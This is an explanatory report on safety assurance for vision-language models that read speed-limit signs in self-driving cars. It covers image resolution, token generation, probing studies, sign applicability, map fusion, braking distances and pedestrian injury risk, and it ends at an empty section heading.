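# Safety assurance for vision-language models that read the road in self-driving cars

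## Vision-language models in cars and what safety assurance means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, such as a description of a scene, an answer to a question or a number. Carmakers, robotaxi companies and their suppliers have begun using VLMs in driving systems and to develop those systems. They want VLMs mainly for situations that older software handles badly, such as a police officer waving traffic through a junction. Safety assurance means collecting evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and presenting it so that someone outside the company can judge it.

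Speed-limit signs make a convenient test case. Cars have read them with cameras since about 2008, when the feature appeared on the Vauxhall Insignia, so vision-language models can be compared with an older technology. The right answer is a number that anyone at the roadside can check. A misreading is an output that gives a sign a value or meaning it does not have, and it can look normal. If the sign shows 30 and the model gives 80, the output is still an ordinary speed limit, and nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

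### How a VLM arrives at a number

The older kind of sign reader is a classifier, a network that engineers train on labelled pictures of signs from a fixed list. For each new picture, it computes a score for every sign on the list. The scores add up to 1, and the software picks the highest. Suppose a muddy speed-limit sign scores 0.55 for 80 and 0.43 for 30. The software picks 80, which may be wrong, but the scores show the near tie, and an engineer can add a rule that discards any reading below 0.9. However, a sign that is not on the list still gets the highest-scoring label unless someone has built in a way to reject it, and classifiers can also give a wrong label a high score.

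Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, draw the contrast in terms of training. The traditional network learns one task from a closed set of labelled examples and generalises poorly beyond it. A VLM learns from very large collections of images paired with text, and generalises well. The survey also names what comes with this: heavy computing demands, failures on unfamiliar input, and hallucination, which is a report of something that is not in the image. (Its authors count as VLMs some models that only match pictures to phrases. Here the word means a model that generates text.)

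A VLM cuts the image into small patches. An image encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small adapter converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The VLM also splits the question, such as "What is the speed limit?", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes the same front end in models that control robots and cars.

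The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the sequence. For an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(answer | image, question) = P(y₁ | image, question) × P(y₂ | y₁, image, question) × …

A model that writes numbers digit by digit might read the muddy sign by giving 0.55 to "8" and 0.43 to "3" as the first token, then 0.99 to "0" as the second. Its output is "80", which doesn't show how close the first two probabilities were. An engineer with access to the token probabilities can still see this, so the difference from a classifier is smaller than it first looks. But each probability is for the next piece of text and depends on the text already written. If the model first writes "The sign on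 the right shows a limit of 80" and gives the number again at the end, the final "80" will have a probability close to 1, because it only has to match the earlier sentence.

Generating text this way also takes time. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*, reports on three researchers who had general-purpose language models drive a Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot. The car moved in short lurches, as one would expect if it had to wait for each answer. The delay a driving system can tolerate depends on where the model sits in the system.

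### Where the model sits and how far an error travels

In the simplest arrangement, the VLM replaces the classifier in direct perception. It takes an image and a question and returns a number. That number becomes the perceived speed limit, which is the limit the vehicle's system settles on, perhaps after comparing the number with a map. If the limit is wrong, a dashboard display will misinform the driver, and a cruise control that follows the limit automatically can make the car accelerate.

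Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a VLM to supplement a faster system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both components. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions. The other is a driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, for rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lanes may be physically clear, but the VLM's signal prompts the car to turn around or take another route. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls these signals "hints" and says it uses VLMs this way because, on their own, they are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness.

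A bad hint is one input among several, so it can do harm only if it changes the planned path. Waymo also runs a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. How much this would help against a misread speed limit depends on where the checking layer gets its own figure for the limit, and neither post includes that detail. If it used the same reading, a plan to drive at 80 in a 30 zone would pass.

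This design is in commercial service, unlike EMMA, an earlier design that is easily confused with it. EMMA was a single model built on Gemini that generated the car's path directly from sensor data, and Waymo (2024) presented it as research. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes EMMA as a prototype and reports that Waymo's fleet now runs on the later foundation model.

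A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output driving actions or a planned path as well as text. The British company Wayve tested one called LINGO-2 on public roads in 2024, the first such test according to Automotive World's *Driving with Language*. By 2026, VLAs were in cars that people can buy. Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker has mass-produced its own model, MACH VLA, and deployed it in vehicles. The model combines perception, prediction and planning. News18a reported that in September Li Auto sent a distilled version, a smaller model derived from the original, to older cars, reaching nearly a million users.

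A VLA can misread a speed limit and plan a path from it without ever outputting the limit as a number. The only trace of the error might be the spacing between points on the path. NVIDIA publishes an open family of VLAs called Alpamayo, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) gives the output format as 64 points, one every tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds. At a steady 30 km/h those points are about 0.8 metres apart, and at 80 km/h about 2.2 metres.

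Companies disagree about whether to keep language in the driving process. Alpamayo produces a written explanation along with each path, which NVIDIA presents as a way to inspect and audit decisions. The explanation is only useful for that if it matches what the car does. NVIDIA reports that one round of training improved the consistency between the two by 37%, so evidently they don't always match. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) says its VLA 2.0 instead translates perception directly into driving decisions, without an intermediate language step, to gain efficiency and response speed. Engineers therefore have no written explanation to check when they suspect that system misread a sign. The speed argument is also less settled than Waymo's remark suggests, since NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests of its first Alpamayo model. A car at 80 km/h covers about 2.2 metres in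 that time.

Many VLMs and VLAs run only offline, outside the car, where they are used to label training data, grade recorded drives or teach smaller models. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo mainly for offline use. The published models run in data centres, and developers derive compact "student" models from them for the vehicle. As of August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production cars with these student models around late 2026 or early 2027, and it warned against treating download counts as evidence of deployment.

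An error made offline travels the furthest, because it can end up in every car that carries the resulting model. Sathyam and Li set out the usual method of training a student, known as distillation. For each example the teacher assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible answer i, the student assigns qᵢ, and training reduces the difference

L = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This quantity reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, whether or not the teacher was right. If the teacher regularly misreads a certain style of 30 sign as an 80, a student that learns perfectly will do the same, though training can also include correct labels from another source to counteract this. Scattered labelling mistakes may partly cancel out, but the student learns consistent ones. NVIDIA reports a similarity score of 0.652 between the labels from Alpamayo 2 Super, its largest model, and those of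 human experts on about 8,000 clips. That score measures similarity of wording, so it doesn't show how often a label contained a wrong number.

Finally, a VLM can serve as a run-time checker, testing another component's output while the car is driving. A checker that would miss a misreading does no harm until the main reader makes one. False alarms have an immediate effect, since wrongly overruling a correctly read speed limit of 80 could make the car brake on a fast road. Waymo describes its own checking layer as AI-based and borrowing from generative AI, but does not call it a VLM.

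### Who has to catch the error

How much the same wrong number matters depends on whether a person is driving. The usual terms come from the engineering body SAE, whose standard J3016 sorts automation features into Levels 0 to 5. Features up to Level 2 are driver assistance. The car may steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and "must constantly supervise", according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). Features from Level 3 up are automated driving, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the complete driving task to the system while the feature is on. Systems that only inform or warn the driver, such as a dashboard symbol showing the speed limit, fall outside the levels because they don't change the driver's role.

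With driver assistance, the driver is supposed to catch the misread sign by noticing that the car has begun to speed up, remembering or seeing the real limit, and braking. At Level 4 no one in the car has that duty, so the system must either detect the error itself or behave safely in spite of it. This failure is hard to handle at Level 3 because the person may look away from the road but must take over when the system requests it, and a system that has read the limit as 80 with no sign of uncertainty has nothing to trigger a request.

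Marketing can blur the distinction between supervised and driverless systems. XPENG's chief executive called VLA 2.0 the company's first version "designed to achieve full autonomous driving", but the notes at the end of the same announcement describe it as a supervised system. Li Auto's filing also refers to assisted driving. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in August that XPENG robotaxis with the second-generation VLA had received clearance for tests on designated roads in Guangzhou without a safety operator in the driver's seat. The same family of models is therefore being used both with and without a driver behind the wheel, and a record that looks acceptable with an attentive driver is not enough to show that a car is safe without one.

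A record on one set of roads also does not carry over to another. Every feature has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for traffic jams on freeways and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. It treats the level and the ODD together as the developer's promise to the public. The ODD determines which signs a model must be able to read. Speed limits change from miles per hour to kilometres per hour when a car crosses from Northern Ireland into Ireland, so a model can read every digit correctly there and still produce the wrong speed. If the ODD includes that border, the evidence must cover driving across it.

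### When nothing is broken

Two international standards cover different ways a car's electronics can cause harm. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unacceptable risk caused by hardware or software faults. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unacceptable risk caused by the limits of a system that works as designed.

Two cars could each pass a 30 sign and take the limit to be 80 for different reasons. In the first car, the model reads 30 correctly, but a memory fault then corrupts the stored value. In the second, the model outputs 80 because mud has filled the open left side of the 3, although the camera, computer and program are all working as designed. Error-detecting memory, or a second computer to compare results with, could catch the corrupted value in the first car. Replacing parts in the second car would not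 correct the misreading, and a second computer running the same model on the same image would probably output 80 as well.

This is why SOTIF is the closer fit for most misreadings. Functional safety still matters because a VLM runs on hardware that can fail, but evidence of functional safety is easy to confuse with evidence for SOTIF. For example, NVIDIA points out that its vehicle operating system is certified to ASIL D, the strictest integrity level in ISO 26262. That certification is evidence about faults in the platform, but it doesn't show whether a model running there can tell a muddy 3 from an 8.

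The boundary between a development fault and a design limit is less clear for a model that learns from data than for ordinary software. If a mislabelled batch of training images caused the model to answer 80, one engineer might call that a development fault and another a design limit. In either case, nobody can verify the model against a complete list of correct outputs, because nobody can write one for every image the camera might deliver. A manufacturer can instead show how the model performs across its ODD, find the conditions that make it fail, and limit what the car does with a wrong answer.

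Regulators have begun to ask for this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first global UN rules for driverless systems, dated 24 June 2026 in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), take that approach. The safety case for a VLM that reads signs has to include enough evidence to justify relying on its output for a particular purpose. If the output is a symbol on the dashboard, the evidence has to cover what a driver does on seeing a wrong one. If the output sets the speed of an empty taxi, the evidence has to cover every error a driver would have caught.

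## From a sign in the camera image to a speed command

Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road, and a sign at the edge of a village sets a limit of 30 km/h. Before the car slows down, its software has to capture the sign, shrink the image to a size the VLM can process, generate the digits, turn them into a number with a unit, decide whether the sign applies to this car, compare the limit with a map, store the limit, and give the speed controller a new target. A VLA may combine several of these steps without outputting the number. The steps are easiest to follow in the simplest setup, where a VLM answers a question about the speed limit.

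### Pixels and resizing

A camera image that is 3,840 pixels wide and covers 120 degrees has 32 pixels per degree, if the lens spreads them evenly. A digit 0.3 metres high and 60 metres away spans about 0.29 degrees, or about 9 pixels. Many systems then shrink the image before the VLM processes it. Reducing the width from 3,840 to 960 pixels leaves the digit about 2 pixels high.

That is too small to hold the shape of a digit. The smallest pixel fonts that people can comfortably read draw digits about five pixels high and three wide, and even there a 3 and an 8 differ by only two pixels, both on the left edge. The digit grows as the car gets closer, but at 80 km/h there isn't much time:

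| Distance to the sign | Time left at 80 km/h | Digit height, full image | Digit height, resized image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.7 s | 9 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 30 m | 1.4 s | 18 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 15 m | 0.7 s | 37 pixels | 9 pixels |

Resizing therefore cuts the system's reading distance by three quarters. A lens that keeps straight lines straight can reduce it further, because it puts more of the pixels at the edges of the picture. With the same image width and viewing angle, that would leave only about 19 pixels per degree in the middle. A second camera with a narrow view helps a great deal, since 3,840 pixels over 30 degrees would make the same digit about 37 pixels high at 60 metres.

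Engineers shrink images because computing power in a car is limited. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways small VLMs handle large images. Some accept any size up to a limit and downsize whatever exceeds it. Others cut the image into tiles of a fixed size and process the tiles in parallel. With tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, a common size, a full frame of 3,840 by 2,160 would need about 45 tiles, compared with 6 for a frame of 960 by 540. Each tile adds tokens for the language model to process, which adds delay.

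Alternatively, a separate detector can find the sign in the full-size image and pass only that crop to the VLM, which keeps the digits at full resolution. However, the VLM never receives a sign that the detector misses, and a tight crop can cut off the small plate under the sign or the lane the sign applies to.

### From pixels to tokens

In a typical encoder, each patch is a square 14 pixels wide. The adapter often merges four neighbouring patches into one, so each image token that reaches the language model covers a square 28 pixels wide. At 60 metres, a sign 0.75 metres across is about 23 pixels wide in the full image, so the whole sign, including both digits, can fall inside one token with some sky and part of the pole. In the resized image, the sign is 6 pixels wide.

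A token is a long list of numbers that can hold a lot of detail, but only detail the encoder has learned to keep. In the usual design, the encoder also runs without access to the question, so it processes the trees, the road surface and the sign in the same way. Only the language model, which runs afterwards, receives the question about the sign.

### Generating the digits

If the language model writes its answer digit by digit, the first token decides between 30 and 80. Nothing in the usual training method makes the model prefer the less dangerous mistake. For each training example the loss is

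L = −log P(y₁ | image, question) − log P(y₂ | y₁, image, question) − …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the correct tokens. Only the probability of the correct token enters the sum. Suppose the right answer is 30. One model gives 0.6 to "3", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "4" as the first digit. Another gives 0.6 to "3", 0.1 to "8" and 0.3 to "4". Both have the same loss on that token, −log 0.6, or about 0.51. But if the software drew digits at random with these probabilities, and the second digit were always 0, the first model's answers would exceed the true limit by 16 km/h on average and the other model's by 8.

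The training step has the same blind spot. It lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to the probability that the model gave it, so an "8" at 0.3 gets exactly the same correction as a "4" at 0.3. An engineer can change this by adding a term such as

Σ P(v) × C(v, 30),

where v runs over the possible answers and C is the cost of answering v when the sign shows 30. Somebody then has to decide how dangerous each wrong number is.

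Language models also tend to favor familiar readings. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) tested models on written characters that contained errors. Most often, models failed by silently replacing a malformed character with the nearest normal one, which removed the error they were supposed to find. A model that does this would also read a muddy or damaged digit as a clean one without mentioning the damage. Models can also misread a single digit in clean text. *Reasoning-OCR* (2025), a test of reasoning about text in images, gives the example of a model that read a small "28.88" as "28.86".

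### How accurately VLMs read signs

Few studies directly measure how well VLMs read speed limits. The closest is *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* by Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025). They placed a simulated car 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres from a traffic sign, with 50 images at each distance, and asked each VLM to pick the sign from a list. "Speed limit 30" was one of the options, and random guessing would have scored 20%. Nine small models, the kind that could run in a car, scored between 51.6% and 86.4%. A much larger model, InternVL3-78B, scored 82.8%, and people scored 82.6%.

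Sign reading was the only one of the ten tasks in this benchmark where VLMs matched people, and the two models from Alibaba's Qwen family lost almost no accuracy up to 30 metres. That is encouraging, but the test was easy because the images came from a simulator with otherwise empty roads and the models only had to pick from a list. The score treats all wrong choices alike, so it doesn't show how many errors were wrong speed limits rather than other kinds of sign. The human figure is rough, since it comes from 23 people who each saw one sign per distance.

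The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Asking "What traffic sign is visible in the image?" instead of the original question changed the sign accuracy of one small model, InternVL2.5-2B, by 24.4 percentage points. The other models' sign accuracy changed by less than 5 points. A carmaker can keep the wording constant, but then has to test the model with exactly that wording and retest it after any edit.

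Results are worse on signs that carry more than one piece of information. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested VLMs on complex signs without training them for the task. InternVL3-78B scored highest at describing them, with 68.0%, and the small version of the same model scored 54.1%. The paper describes this as the first known capability test dedicated to traffic signs. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than a million images in 454 categories, with separate tests for rare signs, unclear images and unfamiliar regions. Preprocessing crops each image to the sign, so the benchmark measures only how well a model recognizes signs that have already been located.

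All these tests used models that companies have since replaced, but two 2026 papers cover more recent commercial models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four of them on eye charts, asking which way each symbol pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% of the symbols right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. Longer reasoning raised Grok's score by 32.5 points and Gemini's by 21.4, but lowered GPT's by 3.7. Claude scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a shortened one when tested through its programming interface. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same questions as typed text and as pictures of that text. GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower on the pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1.6 points lower. Preliminary tests with two smaller models showed the lowest accuracy with very small type.

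Gemini came last in one of these tests and lost very little in the other, though the versions may have differed. General skill with images is a poor guide to how well a model reads a 30 sign at 60 metres, so a carmaker would have to measure that directly, with the camera, resizing and prompt the car will use.

### Missing information and unstated information

When a VLM answers 80 for a 30 sign, the encoder may have lost the difference between the two numbers, or the information may have been in the model and the model still wrote the wrong token. The output is the same in both cases. Researchers can try to separate them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activations while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can distinguish two situations that the model's answers do not, the information was in the model.

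The 2026 study by Theodoridis and colleagues did this for road scenes. They used a simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was present, how many traffic barrels stood in the road, which of a truck's indicators was on, or which way a bicycle faced. The object appeared 5 to 50 metres away. They trained probes on every layer of five VLMs with fewer than four billion parameters, one of them in two versions.

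The presence of an object could be read from inside the models almost perfectly up to 20 metres, and less reliably from 30 metres on. The information was lost in the image encoder, and the language model recovered part of it, presumably because it also received the question and could pick out what was relevant. Smaller details were lost at shorter distances. At 20 metres or more, the encoder no longer kept enough detail to tell which indicator was on. At 30 metres, a traffic barrel measured 34 by 43 pixels, and the models already represented it less well than they did a pedestrian. A speed-limit digit at 60 metres takes up far fewer pixels than that barrel.

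Theodoridis and colleagues call such a loss a perceptual failure. They call it a cognitive failure when the information reaches the model's last layer but the answer is still wrong. InternVL3.5 gave a clear example of this with the truck at 5 metres. A probe identified the active indicator almost every time, but the model's own answers were close to guessing. A model tuned for driving showed broadly the same patterns as the general models.

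A probe might pick up a pattern that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers along the direction the probe had found. The model's descriptions changed to match for every concept except orientation. For example, a person disappeared from one description, and one traffic barrel became two in another. Probes for pedestrians also worked on real photographs, detecting whether a pedestrian was present with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy.

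Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, found a similar gap for numbers, though they studied vehicle speeds and did not test speed-limit signs. They showed VLMs front-camera images from real drives and asked how fast the camera car was going. With five images, the answers of three models they examined closely were wrong by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h on average, while probes on the same models' internal states were wrong by only 4.7 to 5.8 km/h. The models' answers were hardly better than giving the same middle value for every image, which would have produced an average error of 10.5 km/h.

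The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on 6,000 labelled examples and the VLMs had no such training. When they also trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL, to state the speed, its average error fell from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h and matched a probe's. Much of the problem was therefore in turning internal information into a number, and training could fix it. The trained model's answers still showed some odd patterns, though. It used only 44 different whole numbers, 82% of its nonzero answers were even, and it never produced several speeds that were common in its training data.

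Neither study tested digits on signs, but their method would also work for them. An engineer could make pairs of images that differ only in whether a sign shows 30 or 80, and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe fails at 60 metres, the car needs a better camera, less resizing or a better encoder. If the probe succeeds but the model's answer is still wrong, more pixels won't help much, and the engineer should look at the training or how the software obtains the answer.

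### From text to a number with a unit

The speed controller needs a number, so software has to extract one from the VLM's text. If the VLM answers "The limit is 30; the 80 sign is for the motorway", a parser that takes the last number gets 80. Engineers can tell the model to answer in a fixed format, but models don't always follow it. In tests by Winter and colleagues, MiniCPM-V, given five images, produced no usable number for 22.5% of the questions about the car's current speed. NVIDIA's VLA Alpamayo-1.5 did not reliably follow the required format, so the researchers gave it multiple-choice questions.

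The requested answer format can also change the answer. Winter and colleagues asked for the same speed once as a category and once in km/h. With single images, 18.4% of the answer pairs flatly contradicted each other, for example by calling a vehicle stopped and then giving it a speed of 18 km/h or more. A system that asks for a speed limit in two formats could use such contradictions as a warning.

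A parser can compare the number the model reads with a list of the country's speed limits. This removes answers such as 28 or 800, but not an incorrect 80, because 80 is a legal limit on many roads.

Most speed limit signs don't show the unit, so the software usually infers it from the country the car is in. If the software still assumes miles per hour after the car enters a country that uses kilometres, it will treat a correctly read 50 as about 80 km/h and an 80 as about 129 km/h. The opposite mistake turns a limit of 30 mph into 30 km/h, or about 19 mph, and the car obstructs the traffic behind it.

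### Whether the sign applies

Even with the right digits and the right unit, the result may not be the applicable speed limit, which is the legal limit for this vehicle on this stretch of road. A few common cases:

| What the camera sees | What the system also has to establish | What happens if it only reads the number |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 sign beside a motorway exit lane | Whether the car is taking the exit | The car brakes to 60 on the motorway |
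| A 50 sign with a plate showing a lorry | What kind of vehicle this is | A car slows to 50 although a higher limit applies |
| A 30 sign with a plate reading "7–17 h" | The local time | The car drives at 30 all night |
| A 70 with lines through it, in a town where the general limit is 50 | That the sign ends the 70 limit, and which limit then applies | The car drives at 70 where 50 is allowed |

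The first three mistakes in the table make the car drive too slowly, but the same kinds of mistake can also make it drive too fast. For example, a car may still follow the motorway sign after taking the exit, or a lorry may follow the limit for cars. Some signs set a limit without showing a number, such as the yellow town-name sign in Germany, which starts a general limit of 50 km/h. Some numbers on the road do not apply to other vehicles, such as the stickers on the back of French lorries that show the lorry's own maximum speed.

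*Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) includes a driving-theory question with a photograph of two speed-limit signs. The upper sign shows 70, and the lower one shows 50 and has a plate for goods vehicles, so a car may drive at up to 70 and a goods vehicle at up to 50. A VLM can read both numbers correctly and still answer wrongly if it doesn't connect the plate with the lower sign or hasn't been told which vehicle it is in.

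On large roads, the speed limit can depend on the lane. *SignEye*, by Yang, Han and colleagues, shows a Chinese motorway where the signs allow 100 to 120 km/h in one car lane, 80 to 120 in the next, 80 to 100 in a truck lane and 60 to 80 in another. Software that picked the highest number in the image would return 120 for all four lanes. Yang and colleagues argue that VLMs that take in the whole image have trouble with such signs because they don't work out where the car is relative to each one. In their own system, separate models first mark the roads, lanes and groups of signs. A VLM then describes each group in a fixed sentence form and assigns it to the car's own lane, a neighbouring lane or all lanes. The last step compares the descriptions with the vehicle's type, size, weight and speed.

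Splitting the task this way lets engineers inspect the output of each stage. If the system returns 120 for a car in the truck lane, they can see whether it misread the sign or misidentified the lane. The split also adds more sources of error, because a wrong lane boundary now produces a wrong speed limit even when the VLM has read every sign correctly.

### Merging with the map and holding the value

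Many cars also have a map with speed limits, which the software has to combine with the camera's reading. The map may be older than the sign, especially at road works, and the camera may have misread or missed the sign. Using the map to catch camera errors is part of the run-time checks.

Combining the map and camera readings by putting the map's speed limit into the prompt carries a particular risk with VLMs. Winter and colleagues tested something similar with vehicle speed. Adding the car's true speed to the question improved the models' answers about current speed, but when the added speed was false, most models followed it even though the images contradicted it. On a three-way choice between stopped, slow and moderate speed, the median score fell to 11%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. If VLMs treat a speed limit in the prompt the same way, they would often answer 80 when the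 prompt mentions a map limit of 80. The system would then record that the camera and map agree, although the camera had contributed nothing. Keeping the map value out of the prompt and comparing the two numbers afterwards avoids this.

After a sign passes out of view, the system has to hold its value until something replaces it, so a misreading that lasts half a second can set the perceived speed limit for several kilometres. Missing a sign has a similar effect, because the system keeps the old limit. In the village example, a system that misses the 30 sign and one that misreads it as 80 both end up with a perceived limit of 80.

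To avoid acting on one bad frame, engineers usually require several frames to agree. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such a rule on real roads. The system looks for temporary speed limits at road works, which maps often lack. It accepts a limit from an ordinary printed sign only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames in a row and reading the same value in at least 80% of them. At about 15 frames per second, this takes about a second, during which a car travelling at 55 mph covers roughly 25 metres.

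The test used about 35 minutes of driving, with 39 printed signs showing 25 or 55 mph. Precision, the share of reported signs that were correct, was 95.45%. Recall, the share of actual signs that the system reported, was 53.85%. These percentages correspond to 21 correct reports, one false detection and 18 missed signs. The system never gave a sign the wrong value, but there were too few readings to show that such errors are rare. Most of the misses came from unstable readings in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog. In nine of the ten recorded drives, the system still detected the first or second sign it passed.

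The low recall is largely due to the strict rule. Whether the rule is worth the missed signs depends on which limit the car keeps in the meantime. A car that stays at 25 after missing a 55 sign is a nuisance, but one that misses a 25 sign drives past road workers at 55, more than twice the limit.

The drives also passed seven electronic message boards. The system read the correct limit from all three that the camera captured clearly and completely. It could not reliably read the other four; two were blurred and two showed only part of the message. Partial captures happen because the boards' LEDs switch on and off very quickly, and many cameras record an image row by row, so some rows catch the LEDs while they are off. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tried merging neighbouring frames, which made the message easier for a person to read, but the text-recognition software still did not give consistently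 confident readings. Missing rows and strokes are worrying in speed limits because an 8 without its left-hand strokes looks like a 3.

A speed limit at road works also has to start and end in the right place. In a separate test on 490 video sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the work zones, and 68.7% of its detections were real work zones. Its estimate of when the car entered the zone was off by 4.7 seconds on average, or about 115 metres at 55 mph.

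Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about how well VLMs read numbers, because a conventional detector and classifier read the printed signs and ordinary text-recognition software read the boards. Its vision-language model, CLIP, which matches pictures to phrases, only checked whether the scene looked like a construction site. Adding CLIP to the detector reduced false work-zone alarms from 12.3 to 7.8 per hour, and further smoothing over time reduced them to 4.2.

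### Setting the target speed

The last step turns the perceived speed limit into a target for the speed controller. Some systems add an offset the driver has chosen. The software also has to decide when the new target takes effect. A higher limit should apply only from the sign onwards, so a car that reads an 80 sign from 60 metres away must not speed up yet. A lower limit requires the car to start braking before it reaches the sign.

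To slow from 80 to 30 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 106 metres. At that distance, the digit in the example is 5 pixels high in the full image and just over 1 pixel high in the resized one. A system that first reads the sign at 60 metres has to brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared to reach 30 km/h in time, which passengers would notice. If it cannot read the sign until the digit is 9 pixels high in the resized image, only 15 metres remain. With gentle braking, the car then passes the sign at about 75 km/h and reaches 30 km/h about 90 metres into the village. Requiring one second of agreement before braking adds another 22 metres.

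All of that assumes the VLM reads the sign correctly. If it answers 80, the target speed doesn't change and the car doesn't brake. The log shows a detected sign, a valid speed limit and a car keeping to it.

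## How much harm a misread number can do

A car that misreads a 30 limit as 80 may still drive well below 80 because of a bend, a slower car ahead, a cautious driver or a lower limit in the map. The same misreading can be harmless in a traffic jam and fatal on an empty village street. To judge how dangerous it is, an engineer needs to know the true limit, the reported limit, the kind of road and whatever else restricts the car's speed.

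### Readings that are too high

In the village example, the car is already doing 80 km/h when it reaches the sign, so the danger starts at the sign. A car already driving at 30 km/h that misreads a repeat sign has to speed up first. At a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared, it reaches 50 km/h after about 41 metres and 80 km/h after about 141 metres. The driver has just under four seconds to notice before the car reaches 50 km/h, and on a short street it may never reach 80 km/h.

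Even 50 is dangerous in a 30 zone, because a faster car covers more ground before it starts braking and then needs more distance to stop. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before braking and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a).

Take a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. From 30 km/h, the car covers 4.2 metres before braking and 5.0 metres while braking, so it stops in about 9.1 metres. Now suppose a pedestrian steps out exactly 9.1 metres ahead. A car that was going faster reaches that point at a speed u, where

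u² = v² − 2a × (d − v × t).

| Speed when the pedestrian steps out | Speed at 9.1 m | Chance of serious injury or death | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | stopped | none | none |
| 40 km/h | 31 km/h | about 18% | about 1% |
| 50 km/h | 46 km/h | about 46% | about 5% |
| 80 km/h | 80 km/h | about 95% | about 80% |

From 50 km/h, the car travels 6.9 of the 9.1 metres before it starts braking, and hits the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. Above about 66 km/h, it reaches the pedestrian before it starts braking. The half-second delay suits a quick automatic system. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, which is more realistic for a person, a car at 30 km/h needs 17.5 metres to stop, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance before it starts braking.

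The injury figures in the table come from formulas in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024), which were fitted to 202 American crashes. The figures assume a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for that sample, and they are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. Such estimates vary a lot. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of deaths and estimated the risk of death at 5% at 30 km/h, 13% at 40 and 29% at 50. On that curve, an impact at 46 km/h kills about one pedestrian in five, roughly four times the share in the table.

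Part of the gap probably comes from how researchers collected the data. Crash investigators tend to record severe crashes more often than mild ones, and studies that don't correct for this overestimate the risk. Monfort and Mueller corrected for it by weighting their cases to match national figures. Most of the studies that Hussain and colleagues pooled had no such correction. When Hussain and colleagues looked only at the weighted studies, the result changed little. However, that check compared how quickly the odds of death rise with speed. Recording too many fatal crashes mainly raises the estimated risk at every speed and leaves the rate of increase almost unchanged, so the check could easily have missed the problem. Better car fronts and faster medical care may also have lowered the risk since the older studies.

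The two sources agree much more closely on the rate of increase. Each extra km/h raises the odds of death by about 11% in the pooled studies and about 13% in the American data. For ranking misreadings, this rate matters more than the exact risk at any one speed.

The harm also depends on the vehicle. Monfort and Mueller estimate that when the impact speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury or death rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height, but from 11% to 91% for a median pickup truck. Their sample excluded children under 16, and a short person is more exposed to a high bonnet. The same misreading by the same sign reader should therefore do more harm in a large pickup than in a small car.

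### Readings that are too low

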